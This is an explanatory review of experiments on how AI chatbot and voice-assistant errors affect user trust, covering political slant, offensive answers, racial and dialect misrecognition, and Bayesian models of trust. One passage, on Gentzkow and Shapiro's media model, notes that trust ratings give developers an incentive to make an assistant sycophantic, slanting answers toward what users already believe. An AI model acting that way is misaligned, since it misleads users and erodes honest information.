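The best evidence that politics makes little difference comes from two fact-checking experiments with 705 Americans in total, reported in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026). Participants rated their trust in eight political headlines from 1 to 5, questioned a chatbot about each headline, and then rated the headline again. The researchers built a left-leaning and a right-leaning chatbot by limiting the news outlets each could search and instructing each to reflect its side's principles.

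Most participants could tell which way a chatbot leaned politically, but they still adjusted their trust in headlines to match its verdicts. When a chatbot called a true headline true, trust in the headline rose by 0.93 points in the first experiment and 1.09 in the second. When it called a false headline false, trust fell by 0.78 and 0.85 points.

In the first experiment, where everyone used both chatbots, trust in true headlines rose slightly more after a conversation with the congruent one, but the difference was negligible. In random pairs of rating changes, one for each chatbot, the change for the congruent chatbot would be larger only 11 percentage points more often than it would be smaller. For false headlines, the political distance participants perceived between themselves and the chatbot made no detectable difference.

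Partisanship mattered more for true headlines that favoured the other side. Participants' trust in these headlines rose less when they thought the chatbot was far from them politically than when they thought it was closer to the middle. DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants were in a similar position, because they all heard an unwelcome answer from a chatbot that might be on the other side. But the chatbot's politics did not seem to matter when people learned that a headline favouring their own side was false, which is also unwelcome, so it is uncertain whether a source with different politics loses influence mainly when it reports something unwelcome.

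The two studies differ in other ways that may explain the gap. DiGiuseppe and Robison told people outright that ChatGPT favoured the other party, and ChatGPT then attacked a belief they had already stated. The study by He and colleagues only gave examples of the outlets each chatbot would search, and people may not have had firm opinions about the headlines. The fact-checking chatbots also cited their sources and, where possible, consulted established fact-checkers such as Snopes.

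People also followed these chatbots' wrong verdicts. When a chatbot called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell by about a point, roughly as much as it rose after a correct verdict. When a chatbot called a false headline true, trust in the headline rose by 0.45 points in the first experiment and 0.27 in the second. These errors were about politics, but the chatbots may not have lost any trust because of them, since nothing suggests that most participants noticed.

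He and colleagues varied the chatbot's partisanship but did not assign its errors to particular participants. The errors arose naturally, in roughly one verdict in ten. The researchers also measured trust in the headlines rather than in the chatbot. This is closer to measuring reliance, since someone might accept a chatbot's verdict on a headline while thinking less of the chatbot.

In the second experiment, participants chose which chatbot to use, and 89% of liberals chose the left-leaning one while 64% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. An assistant with a partisan reputation may persuade the people who try it, but many others may never try it, and the ratings could fail to measure that loss.

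### Offensive answers and failed commands

*Off the Mark* (Mueller, Kuester and von Janda, 2022) varied an AI's errors, and its results go against the claim in most cases. In two of the experiments, participants imagined asking a voice assistant to tell a joke in front of family and friends. Some imagined a technical error, in which the assistant either asked them to repeat the command three times before giving up or did not respond. Others imagined a social error, the paper's term for an answer that completes the task but breaks a social norm. The minor social error was an offensive joke about blondes, and the severe one was a racist joke about people of colour.

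Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether they would use the assistant in future.

| Error | First experiment (268 people) | Second experiment (339 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Minor technical | 3.44 | 3.35 |
| Minor social | 5.37 | 4.62 |
| Severe technical | 3.41 | 3.52 |
| Severe social | 3.46 | 2.35 |

People were much more willing to forgive the joke about blondes than a failure to understand the command. They rated the assistant that told it about as likeable and competent as one that told a harmless joke. The racist joke caused a larger loss than a complete failure to respond in the second experiment, but not in the first. If the claim is right, errors that touch on race or gender should cause a larger loss, but only one of the four comparisons shows this.

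A third experiment, with 301 people, measured trust directly. Trust in the assistant's competence was 5.16 when it played an inoffensive song, 4.50 when it played a song with explicit lyrics (a social error), and 3.43 when it ignored requests for music (a technical error). The social error therefore lowered trust by 0.66 points and the technical error by 1.73. Trust in the assistant's goodwill and integrity was also lowest after the technical error, but it was about the same after the explicit song as after the inoffensive one.

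Mueller and colleagues think people expect machines to have little social sense and so overlook small social lapses, while a technical failure undermines the one thing they expect a machine to be good at. The study's design allows for a simpler explanation. Participants may have been rating how useful the assistant was, since one that told the wrong joke or played the wrong song had at least done something, while one that failed technically had done nothing.

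These results are weaker evidence about political answers, because people don't judge a tasteless joke to be false, and the joke need not suggest that the assistant supports a party. The participants were also only imagining the scene, and people may react differently when a real assistant insults someone in front of their family.

### The comparison still missing for AI

| Study | Source | What the researchers varied | Main outcomes |
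|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | Scientific journal | Partisanship | Trust in the journal, requests for its article |
| Güngör and colleagues | Human expert | Disagreement and expertise | Trust in the expert |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | ChatGPT | Warning of bias | Change in belief, trust in chatbots |
| Kim and colleagues | Chatbot with a party label | Disagreement and partisanship | Political attitudes, trust in AI |
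| He and colleagues | Fact-checking chatbots | Partisanship | Trust in headlines |
| Mueller and colleagues | Imagined voice assistant | Type and severity of error | Trust, intention to use |

None of these researchers had an AI make the same factual error on a political subject and a neutral one, so the claim's central comparison appears to be untested for AI, though a simple experiment could test it. The closest result, from Altay and colleagues' news stories, gives no sign of an extra loss of trust.

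A political error could still cost more if it changed what people believed about the source. After reading the wrong ballot figure, a user might decide that the assistant is on the other side. Zhang's experiment and the one by DiGiuseppe and Robison both suggest that this belief is costly once people hold it. The missing information is how often a single error produces it:

average extra loss ≈ share of users who decide the source is on the other side × trust each of them loses as a result

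Suppose each of these users lost 0.845 standard deviations of trust, as Trump supporters did over *Nature*'s endorsement, though that is probably too high for a wrong number. If one user in ten came to this conclusion, the average extra loss would be about 0.08 standard deviations, which a small survey could easily miss. If half did, it would be 0.42. An average loss of 0.08 could also mislead an operator, because nine users might have barely reacted while the tenth lost most of her trust.

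The share might be lowest in a distrustful audience, where many people have already decided that the assistant is against them. A correct answer that contradicts other users' beliefs could lead them to the same conclusion.

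## Errors about the user's own race, gender or speech

Most people see it as a routine error when a voice assistant calls the wrong contact, but it is more personal for a user whose friends' names the assistant never seems to recognise. Liang and Wassink (2026), in *This Wasn't Made for Me*, surveyed 215 speakers of less common English dialects in four parts of the United States. One said that Siri failed on most names "with black cultural roots" and called the wrong people.

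Errors on an ordinary task like placing a call become a matter of identity when a user sees that the assistant keeps failing for her but works for other people. She infers that its makers trained it mostly on other people's speech and concludes that they did not have her in mind. A Navajo speaker in the survey described thinking that "this is not something that was made for me automatically".

The inference has some basis in fact. In 2020, researchers tested speech recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers, according to an abstract in the AI Incident Database. The average word error rate (wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken) was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. Those systems are now old, so the gap may well have changed.

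### The same errors for Black and white users

A higher error rate would reduce trust even if people minded each error equally, so researchers have to give different groups the same errors to find out whether an error reduces trust more when it relates to the user's identity. *Can Voice Assistants Be Microaggressors?* (2023) describes an experiment that did this. Microaggressions are small everyday slights, often unintended, that express a low opinion of someone's group.

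Wenzel et al. (2023) recruited 54 Black and 54 white Americans who regularly used voice technology, and told them they were helping to evaluate a new assistant. Each participant made 14 requests over a video call, including three to warm up, and a hidden researcher played prepared replies. Participants were randomly assigned an assistant that failed on either five requests (35.7%) or one (7.1%).

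In three of the five errors, the assistant failed to understand. In the other two, it played Adele's "Hello" instead of Lionel Richie's and set a timer for 13 seconds instead of 30. The way participants spoke did not affect the replies, which the researchers had written in advance.

Participants then filled in questionnaires about themselves and the assistant. The table compares people who encountered many errors with people of the same race who encountered few.

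| Outcome | Black participants | White participants |
|---|---|---|
| Self-consciousness | Higher | Little difference |
| Positive emotion | Lower | Little difference |
| Individual self-esteem | Lower | Lower, but by less |
| Self-esteem as a member of one's group | Lower | Little difference |
| Rating of the assistant | Lower | Little difference |

Wenzel et al. also predicted more negative emotion, especially anxiety, but their summary of the results does not include it. The two groups did not differ in how the errors affected their absorption in the task, so a loss of interest among Black participants probably doesn't explain the pattern.

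Black participants rated the assistant 5.30 on average when it made few errors and 4.46 when it made many. White participants rated it 4.77 and 5.06, a difference that could be due to chance. The extra loss among Black participants was therefore:

extra loss = (5.30 − 4.46) − (4.77 − 5.06) = 1.13 points

The published figures imply a 95% interval of about 0.5 to 1.8 points. The fall among Black participants alone was 0.96 standard deviations, slightly more than *Nature* lost among Trump supporters by endorsing Biden. However, it took four additional errors to cause that fall. If each contributed equally, one error accounted for about 0.24 standard deviations, which is a noticeable but not drastic loss.

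Some of the 1.13 points may not be a loss. With few errors, Black participants rated the assistant half a point higher than white participants did. They may have expected it to mishear them and given it credit when it mostly didn't. Participants didn't rate the assistant beforehand, so the experiment cannot separate trust lost over errors from goodwill gained by making few of them.

Black participants' ratings were also more than twice as spread out when the assistant made many errors (a standard deviation of 1.14, against 0.48). Some people apparently minded the errors a great deal and others hardly at all, as one would expect if only some took them personally.

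The experiment had about 27 people in each of its four groups, so it could detect only fairly large differences, and small experiments that find a difference tend to exaggerate it. A big fall among white participants is still unlikely, because their data are consistent with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.7.

The rating was an overall evaluation of the assistant, so it may reflect annoyance as well as lost trust. Wenzel et al. took their measurements right after the session, so the ratings don't show whether the effect lasted or whether anyone used voice assistants less afterwards.

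Race is also associated with many other differences between people, and the researchers could randomise only the errors. Kimi Wenzel, in Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Seek to Reduce Harm to Multicultural Users of Voice Assistants*, suggested that Black users suffer more from errors because experiences of miscommunication and racism build up. This fits poorly with the idea that trust falls when a source does something unexpected. People who are often misunderstood should be less surprised by another error, yet they reacted more strongly. Perhaps an error that confirms a long-standing suspicion can reduce trust as much as an unexpected one.

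### Changing one's speech to suit the product

Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, followed 30 African American users for two weeks. Participants kept a diary of their use of voice technology, recorded short videos about these experiences, re-enacted a bad one, and did an assigned task such as emailing a colleague. They also answered questions about their feelings and their speech.

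Errors left 23 of the 30 participants frustrated, 17 bothered, 16 disappointed, 15 angry and 10 anxious. To get better results, 28 had changed the way they talked, for instance by speaking more clearly and avoiding slang. Having to do this bothered 20 of them and made 5 self-conscious, they said. One participant blamed programmers for entering only "common non-ethnic names".

Mengesha and colleagues conclude that errors make people think about their identity, but this seems to have happened to a minority of participants. When asked which of their attributes had come to mind after an error, six participants mentioned race and six mentioned where they were from. Fifteen of 28 agreed that they had to change their speech because the technology doesn't understand people of their racial group, while 9 disagreed, 8 of them strongly.

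These figures are low, given that the researchers chose 30 participants who had all said in a screening survey that they thought errors happened because of the way they spoke. The diaries are good evidence of what the errors are like for people who believe this, but not of how many Black users believe it. Without a comparison group, they also can't show how much of the frustration was specific to Black users, since anyone may be annoyed when a phone dials the wrong person. The researchers asked about satisfaction rather than trust.

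Liang and Wassink's larger, more recent survey included Black, Hispanic, Creole and Native American speakers. Just over half (53.5%) said their problems with voice technology included cultural, ethnic or racial exclusion. When the technology failed to recognise their speech, 82.8% repeated themselves. Where the questionnaire offered more detailed options, 72.9% said they spoke louder and 71.3% slowed down. One person described putting on a "white voice" for Siri.

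Half of the participants (49.8%) also ticked "stop using technology" as a way of coping with failures. Among the 25 people surveyed in Tucson, most of them Native American, 80% did. Liang and Wassink interpret this as abandonment, but every participant also reported using voice technology regularly, so many must have given up on a particular task or device and carried on with others. Three-quarters were willing to give voice samples to improve the products, which doesn't suggest they had rejected them.

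This survey had no comparison group either, and it did not measure trust. Usage figures could not replace a measure of trust, because they would make a user look satisfied even if she had to repeat a request three times in an unnatural voice to get what she wanted.

In the diary study, five of the 30 people blamed errors on the way they had spoken. One participant, in Atlanta, said, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language." Self-blame could preserve users' trust in the assistant while making them feel worse, so a small fall in trust doesn't mean an error did little harm.

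Other people may also blame the speaker for the software's transcription errors. In *Lost in Transcription* (2026), viewers of talks rated both the speaker and the content lower when the automatic subtitles contained errors. A speaker whose accent the software handles badly could therefore lose an audience's respect.

These errors can also harm relationships and safety. For their work on repairs in *Designing for Harm Reduction* (2024), Wenzel and her colleague Geoff Kaufman interviewed 16 people who had problems with voice assistants. According to Carnegie Mellon University, the harms included conflict after a misdirected call and danger when a navigation system could not understand the driver. Someone with an experience like the driver's has good reason to stop relying on the product, even if she doesn't think it is biased.

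### Misgendering and dialect in text chatbots

A text chatbot can misgender a user, assume the wrong religion, or respond to a user's dialect with a caricature of it. There is less evidence about how these mistakes affect trust than about the effect of mishearing a user.

On gender, *MisgenderMender* (2024) surveyed 33 gender-diverse adults in the United States about where they had been misgendered (referred to as the wrong gender) and whether they wanted software to detect, correct or hide it. Participants did not talk to an AI that misgendered them, so the survey can't show whether they would forgive misgendering more or less readily than a wrong film date.

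*Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) measured trust in language models' performance separately from trust in their morality. Participants gave higher ratings for performance. The gap depended on gender, partly because non-binary participants' two ratings diverged. An assistant could therefore lose some users' trust in its morality while keeping their trust in its performance, and a single question about trust might not detect the loss. The study compared groups of users but did not test how a particular error affected them.

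User comments in *Who's Sorry Now* suggest the opposite. After a plain factual error, 9% of comments expressed distrust of the AI, and after a hallucination, in which a chatbot makes something up, 18% did. The study reports no figure for distrust after a biased answer. Under 2% of comments after a biased answer made trust conditional on future performance, compared with 12% after a factual error and 20% after a hallucination. If biased answers always reduced trust the most, users would presumably have mentioned losing trust more often. They might have done so if the bias had concerned them personally.

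Researchers have studied how language models handle African American English more closely than how its speakers react to the models' output. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) tested three models on seven features of the dialect. The dialogue the models wrote contained stereotypes about African Americans' upbringings, though in an extremely positive tone. A reader could find such dialogue patronising even when it contained no insult or false statement, so this kind of failure is hard to catch with a test of factual accuracy.

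Training may be part of the cause. Developers teach a chatbot what people prefer by using reward models, which score possible answers. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) found widespread bias against African American English in these models, which also discouraged chatbots from answering in the dialect when the user had written in it.

An experiment suggests that a chatbot should not copy the user's dialect. In *Finding A Voice* (2025), African American evaluators gave text chatbots lower scores as the chatbots used more features of African American dialect. *Rejected Dialects* also cites evidence that speakers of the dialect rated a chatbot that used it as less trustworthy than one that used standard English. A developer who wants to show respect could therefore lose trust by making a chatbot imitate a user's dialect rather than just understand it.

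These ratings concern a chatbot's style rather than its mistakes. A direct test would have a chatbot misunderstand the same question in two ways, once because of a dialect word and once because of an ordinary ambiguity, and compare the trust lost. *A Mixed-Methods Approach to Understanding User Trust after Voice Assistant Failures* (Mercurio, Baughan and Ma, 2023) shows that it is practical to study how failures affect trust. It used interviews and surveys, and collected 199 examples from 12 sources of failure. Asking speakers of several dialects similar questions would help show how dialect errors affect trust.

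### Errors that are real, obvious and repeated

When an assistant plays Adele for someone who asked for Lionel Richie, or a chatbot calls a woman "he", the user is right that it made a mistake, unlike a user who disbelieves a correct ballot count. Developers can therefore prevent this loss of trust by making the assistant more accurate.

Unlike participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, these users also don't need feedback to notice a bad assistant. A user knows her own name, gender and religion, and usually what she just said, so she notices nearly every mistake about them. She may be less sure of the cause. A single failure could come from background noise, and she has reason to suspect her speech only if the failures repeat or she sees the same product work for someone else.

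Repeated errors also increase the total loss of trust. If failures rose in proportion to the word error rates from 2020 (0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers), Black speakers would have met about 1.8 times as many failures. They would have lost 1.8 times as much trust even if each failure reduced trust equally for both groups. If each failure also reduced Black speakers' trust by twice as much, their total loss would be 3.7 times as large. This is only an illustration, since trust may fall less with each further error, but it shows how a modest extra loss per error could add up for the people who meet the most errors.

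An operator could easily overlook this. Suppose a product has a word error rate of 0.35 for one user in ten and 0.19 for the rest. The average is 0.206, close to the majority's rate. The operator would need separate figures for each dialect to see that the product makes errors almost twice as often for some users.

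## Working out why trust fell and how far the loss will spread

Three users could lose the same amount of trust over the wrong ballot figure, each for a different reason. One decides that the assistant skewed the number to help the other party. Another doesn't suspect its motives, but she was almost sure of the right figure, so she concludes that it makes more mistakes than she had thought. A third dislikes what the answer implies about her party's defeat, and decides the assistant is less trustworthy so that she doesn't have to take the answer seriously.

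An operator cannot tell these users apart from a single trust rating, but they may differ in which later answers they believe and in what would restore their trust. Each explanation has a sign that the operator can recognise.

| Explanation | What the user concludes | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the error as bias | The source is dishonest or partisan | Ratings of goodwill and integrity fall, and an innocent cause restores them |
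| Ordinary updating | The source is less accurate than she thought | The loss depends on how sure she was, whatever the subject, and she also comes to find the claim more likely |
| Defending the group | The source must be wrong, because the answer hurts her side | Her belief in the claim doesn't move, and she gives the source little credit even after proof that it was right |

### Reading the error as bias

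The psychologists John Skowronski and Donal Carlston argued in the late 1980s that the better an act distinguishes one kind of person from another, the more it changes our impression of whoever did it. Honest people seldom lie, but even dishonest people tell the truth most of the time, so a lie is much stronger evidence of a dishonest character than a true statement is of an honest one. When we judge skill, success at something difficult is stronger evidence than failure, because a novice can rarely do what an expert does, while an expert can blunder through tiredness or bad luck.

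Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose a dishonest adviser deliberately misleads people in 20% of answers and an honest one in 1%, a ratio of 20 to 1. Suppose also that a poor adviser makes an innocent mistake in 25% of answers and a competent one in 5%, a ratio of 5 to 1. Someone who starts out 90% sure that her adviser is honest would be only 31% sure after one lie, whereas if she starts out 90% sure that he is competent, she would still be 64% sure after one mistake.

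The same wrong number can therefore reduce trust more when people see it as an integrity violation than when they see it as a competence violation. An error on a political subject is easier to see as dishonest, because a wrong ballot count helps one side, while nobody gains from a wrong film date.

Other research on how people judge each other supports part of this. *The boundary conditions of the liking bias in moral character judgments* reviews evidence that information about someone's morality changes an impression more than information about competence or sociability does. But dishonest acts may have this larger effect only when they are serious. In four studies with Italian and American participants, *You are fair, but I expect you to also behave unfairly* found that people expect a fairly moral person to lapse now and then, more than they expect a fairly immoral person to behave well.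 So a mild lapse is weak evidence against a source that someone considers honest. A ballot count that is somewhat too low looks like a mild lapse, so this explanation predicts a large loss of trust only among users who think it is a deliberate lie.

People do distinguish between a machine's errors and its choices. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues kept the harm the same and varied the reason for it. They had 44 students play two simulated military missions, following a partner who could detect explosives. Half of the students followed a human soldier, and the rest followed a four-legged robot. In each mission an explosive went off a few metres ahead, and the partner then explained why. One explanation was that its sensor had been too weak. The other was that it had knowingly chosen a dangerous route because it was the quickest and they were losing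 time.

The students rated the partner from 1 to 5 at three points in each mission.

| Explanation | Rating | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error | Goodwill | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice | Goodwill | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

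Before they heard a reason, the students mostly doubted the partner's ability. Hearing that a weak sensor was to blame fully restored their belief in the partner's goodwill, while hearing that the partner had made a deliberate choice lowered it further. By the end, the two explanations had produced a gap of 1.1 points in goodwill, 0.6 in integrity and only 0.2 in ability. The pattern was the same whether the partner was a soldier or a robot, but with 22 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

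Some of the gap may come from the wording, since only the partner with the weak sensor admitted a failure, saying "I failed to advise you correctly". The other partner also chose the quick route openly and for a defensible reason, to help the mission. A user who suspects an assistant of favouring a political party has no such explanation and must guess at the cause, as participants did in the first experiment by Jones and colleagues.

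If users' trust returns once they learn that an error had an innocent cause, that is a sign they had read the error as bias. It is a better sign than looking only at which rating fell most. After *Nature*'s endorsement, Trump supporters lowered their ratings of the journal's knowledge even more than their ratings of its fairness.

### Ordinary updating about a source

Even an unbiased user can lose trust in a source that contradicts her. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, give the example of a newspaper reporting that scientists have achieved cold fusion. A reader who thinks this very unlikely has good reason to suspect that the newspaper has poor information or poor judgement. Inaccurate sources contradict the truth more often than accurate ones, so if she is fairly sure of the truth, a contradiction is evidence that the source is inaccurate.

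Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, shows how much a user's trust should fall. Suppose a reliable source is right 95% of the time and an unreliable one 50%. The user is initially 80% sure that the assistant is reliable. The assistant then makes a claim that she thinks has a 5% chance of being true.

1. A reliable source would assert this if it were true and the source got it right, or if it were false and the source got it wrong. The chance is 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095.
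2. An unreliable source would assert it half the time, a chance of 0.5.
3. Trust afterwards = (0.80 × 0.095) ÷ (0.80 × 0.095 + 0.20 × 0.5) = 0.076 ÷ 0.176 ≈ 43%.
4. Belief in the claim afterwards = 0.05 × (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.5) ÷ 0.176 = 0.043 ÷ 0.176 ≈ 24%.

So the answer nearly halves her trust in the assistant but makes her almost five times as ready to believe the claim. An operator who measured only one of these effects would judge the answer a failure if they chose trust and a success if they chose persuasion.

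If the assistant asserts something she thinks 95% likely, the same steps raise her trust only to about 88%. The loss is 37 points and the gain 8, a ratio of 4.7, even though she applied the same rule to both. Part of the imbalance comes from her starting at 80%. Someone who is only 20% sure that the assistant is reliable would fall to about 5% or rise to about 31%, a ratio of 1.4. Ordinary updating therefore predicts that a distrustful audience will lose fewer points of trust over an unwelcome answer, and will gain nearly as many from a welcome one.

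The loss also depends heavily on how sure the user was. This table shows the trust that remains when she starts at 80%.

| How likely she thought the claim | Trust afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1% | 32% |
| 5% | 43% |
| 20% | 65% |
| 50% | 80% |
| 95% | 88% |

If a user has no view on whether an answer is right, the answer doesn't change how much she trusts the AI. This may help explain the news experiments by Altay and colleagues, in which true stories did almost nothing to raise readers' trust in a source that favoured the other party. If readers thought those stories were about as likely to be false as true, they had no reason to trust the source more.

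The calculation doesn't depend on the subject of the question. If the AI gave a film date that she thought was 5% likely to be right, her trust would fall to 43% too. If she is certain the date is wrong, her trust falls to 29%, which is further than it falls over a political answer she only doubts. So under ordinary updating, a political error lowers trust more than a routine one only if people are surer of themselves about politics or have some reason to treat political answers as special evidence.

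Partisans rate the news much as this explanation predicts. In a survey that Gentzkow and Shapiro describe, nearly 30% of conservatives but less than 15% of liberals said they could believe all or most of what Fox News reported. More than 35% of liberals but less than 20% of conservatives said the same of National Public Radio. A well-known experiment also found that people judged research on the death penalty to be better done when it supported their own view. Gentzkow and Shapiro point out that such results fit Bayesian updating as well as they fit a bias towards agreeable information, which psychologists often take them to prove.

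This way of judging sources can make an honest source worse off than a slanted one. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, a news outlet wants only to look accurate and its readers want only the truth. An outlet with imperfect evidence still gains by misreporting some of the findings that contradict its readers' beliefs. If readers are 80% sure of one answer and never learn the truth, and the outlet's evidence is right 90% of the time, their formula implies that the outlet will misreport about 23% of those findings. Everyone might be better off if it did not. Trust ratings give an AI developer the same incentive to make its assistant sycophantic.

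An outlet has less incentive to slant its reports when readers are more likely to find out the truth, and with enough feedback it reports honestly. Gentzkow and Shapiro therefore expect little slant in weather forecasts and more in reports on a distant war or the effects of a tax.

### A source that is accurate except on politics

If the calculation includes only two kinds of source, trust is easy to restore. After the fall to 43%, three correct answers on any subject would bring the user's trust back to about 80%, because she assumes that a source is equally accurate on every subject. She therefore treats a correct film date as evidence about its answers on elections.

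Most people can imagine another kind of source, one that is careful about films and tax but slanted on politics. Suppose she starts out thinking the assistant is 80% likely to be reliable, 10% likely to be slanted and 10% likely to be careless. A careless source is right half the time on every topic. A slanted source is right 95% of the time on neutral questions, but on political ones it gives the other side's version 95% of the time, whatever the truth. The assistant then makes the same claim as before, which suits the other side and which she thinks is only 5% likely to be true. Next it answers ten neutral questions, and she confirms that all ten answers are right.

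| | At first | After the political claim | After ten correct neutral answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant is reliable | 80% | 34% | 44% |
| It is slanted | 10% | 43% | 56% |
| It is careless | 10% | 23% | Under 1% |
| It will be right on a neutral question | 91% | 85% | 95% |
| It will be right on a political question where the truth favours her side | 82% | 46% | 45% |

The ten correct answers cannot restore her trust on politics, and neither could a hundred more correct film dates, because a reliable source and a slanted one would both get them right. The answers rule out carelessness but don't change how likely she thinks slant is relative to honesty after the political claim. They even make her more confident that the assistant is slanted, since she can no longer blame the claim on poor work.

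An answer can restore her trust on politics only if a slanted source would have been unlikely to give it. If the assistant next said something true that favours her own side and that she already thinks is 95% likely, her belief that the assistant is reliable would rise from 44% to about 93%. In practice the rise would be smaller, because a slanted source trying to look fair will occasionally concede a point. The chatbots that Kim and colleagues tested also lost trust when they broke with their party's usual position, which is some reason to doubt that such answers restore trust.

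The possibility that a source is slanted also explains how a political error could reduce trust more than a routine error of the same size. A wrong ballot count is evidence of both carelessness and slant, while a wrong film date can only come from carelessness or bad luck. On political questions, a slanted source is worse than a careless one because it is wrong whenever the truth is inconvenient for its side.

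### Defending the group's beliefs

Motivated reasoning means judging evidence by whether one wants its conclusion to be true. A user who reasons this way to defend her party would look for a reason to dismiss the ballot answer instead of weighing how likely it is to be true. The easiest reason to find is that the assistant is unreliable.

Defending one's group is hard to tell apart from ordinary updating, because the people most attached to a party are often also the surest of its claims. Under either explanation, they will distrust whoever contradicts them. But ordinary updating can still change the belief itself, as in the worked example, where the user's belief in the claim rose from 5% to 24% even as her trust fell. A user who is defending her group should not change her belief at all.

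By that test, motivated reasoning does not seem to dominate people's conversations with chatbots. In both the bias-warning and the fact-checking experiments, people's views moved towards what a chatbot told them even when they thought it was on the other side.

Another test is what people do once they learn who was right. Someone who updates in the ordinary way should credit a source for a correct answer whether or not she had agreed with it. *Epistemic spillovers* (Marks, Copland and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment by Boorman and colleagues in which people judged financial assets, saw someone else's judgement and then learned the result. They gave others considerable credit for correct judgements they had agreed with and barely any for correct judgements they had disagreed with. This goes beyond ordinary updating, but hardly anyone's identity depends on the price of an asset. People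 may be reluctant to credit those who contradict them on any subject, in which case the reluctance need not be any stronger on political questions.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Misinformation, and Ideological Bias*, Manghi had 76 people in a laboratory in Rome classify 30 political news items as true or false and paid them for correct answers. For the last ten items, the screen also showed an AI's estimate of the chance that the item was true. Participants tended to accept false news that suited their politics and reject true news that did not, even though this cost them money. This tendency was stronger for the last ten items.

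That pattern looks like motivated reasoning, but Manghi notes that it could also arise if people honestly interpret ambiguous evidence in light of what they already believe. The way participants used the AI's estimates favours the second explanation. They tended to disregard estimates near the middle of the scale, from 35% to 65%, whether or not those estimates challenged their politics. People defending a side would have ignored the weak estimates that contradicted them and used the ones that supported them. However, everyone saw the three sets of items in the same order, and each person judged only ten items with an estimate, so the experiment could have missed some selective use.

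### From politics to neutral topics

The explanations imply different amounts of spillover from politics to other subjects. If the user decides that the assistant is careless, she should doubt it on every subject. If she decides that it is slanted, she should doubt it on politics but keep asking it about films. This fits the table above, where her confidence on neutral questions fell only from 91% to 85%. If she decides that it is dishonest by character, her doubt could spread to any subject, because an assistant that lies about politics may also lie about tax.

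Marks and colleagues tested this kind of spillover with a task unrelated to politics. Participants sorted coloured shapes into "blaps" and "not blaps" and, in between, gave their opinions on political statements. After each response they saw the answer supposedly given by one of four other participants, who were really computer programs. Two of these sources agreed with the participant on 80% of the political statements and two on 20%. In each pair, one source sorted 80% of the shapes correctly and the other 50%, no better than guessing. Participants learned the correct answer after every shape, so they could judge which sources were good at the task.

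They then rated each source's skill with shapes from 0 to 100.

| Source | First experiment (97 people) | Second experiment (101 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on politics, good at shapes | 75 | 72 |
| Agreed on politics, guessing | 69 | 67 |
| Disagreed on politics, good at shapes | 63 | 62 |
| Disagreed on politics, guessing | 56 | 58 |

Political agreement or disagreement changed ratings of a source's skill by 9 to 13 points, while its actual accuracy changed them by 4 to 7. Accuracy raised the ratings of sources that disagreed with people about as much as it raised those of the others, but not enough to close the gap. A user who thinks a source is slanted only on politics should let that affect her rating of its skill far less than these people did. Marks and colleagues suggest a halo effect, in which a good or bad impression of someone in one respect influences every other judgement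 of them.

When participants could earn a bonus and chose whose answer to see, they chose the accurate source on their own political side 33% of the time in both experiments, and the accurate source on the other side 24% and 23% of the time. The gap was narrower once they had seen an answer that contradicted theirs. They switched to that answer 62% and 58% of the time when it came from the accurate source on their own side, and 58% and 52% of the time when it came from the accurate source on the other side. Politics seems to have affected whom people consulted at least as much as whom they believed.

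One wrong answer is unlikely to do this much damage. Each source gave its opinion on 20 political statements, with opponents disagreeing with the participant 16 times and allies 4 times. If every disagreement counted equally, each of the 12 extra ones lowered the skill rating by about one point out of 100. The researchers also dropped the people who could not tell which sources shared their views, 37% in the first experiment and 46% in the second, so the results describe people who had noticed a source's politics.

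The shapes also followed no rule, so there was little real skill for participants to perceive. They could not judge whether a source's reasons made sense and may have relied on whatever else they knew about it. The sources were also presented as people, and spillover from AI may be weaker. The small fall in general trust in the warning experiment is some evidence of this.

How far the loss of trust spreads may also depend on how easy the question looks. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) reproduces the summary of a study in which people assumed that what is hard for a person is hard for an AI, and so concluded too much from an AI's failures on tasks that people find easy. A user who is certain what happened in an election will think the question is easy, so she may take an answer she disputes as a sign that the assistant can't be trusted with anything harder.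 However, the study did not test political questions.

### From one AI to other AIs and their makers

The Bayesian example so far doesn't explain why an error by one assistant should lower trust in another. People do seem to think that AI systems are much alike, and a user who thinks so would treat what she learned about one as evidence about the rest.

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments with 3,724 people on failures in government services. In one, participants read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care fell from 56 hours a week to 32. The story blamed the cut on either an algorithm or a person. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make wrong calculations in Kentucky. Ratings averaged 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. Technology experts who read about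 a different failure showed a similar gap, so ignorance of how algorithms work probably doesn't explain it.

The gap depended on how alike people thought the systems were. Participants rated algorithms as more alike than people are (5.60 against 4.46), and this accounted for most of the difference in their predictions. When Longoni and colleagues told participants that states used different contractors and that the algorithms had little in common, the rating for the second algorithm fell from 5.28 to 4.64, about the same as for a person. In another experiment, the gap disappeared when a person would make the final decision with the second algorithm's help.

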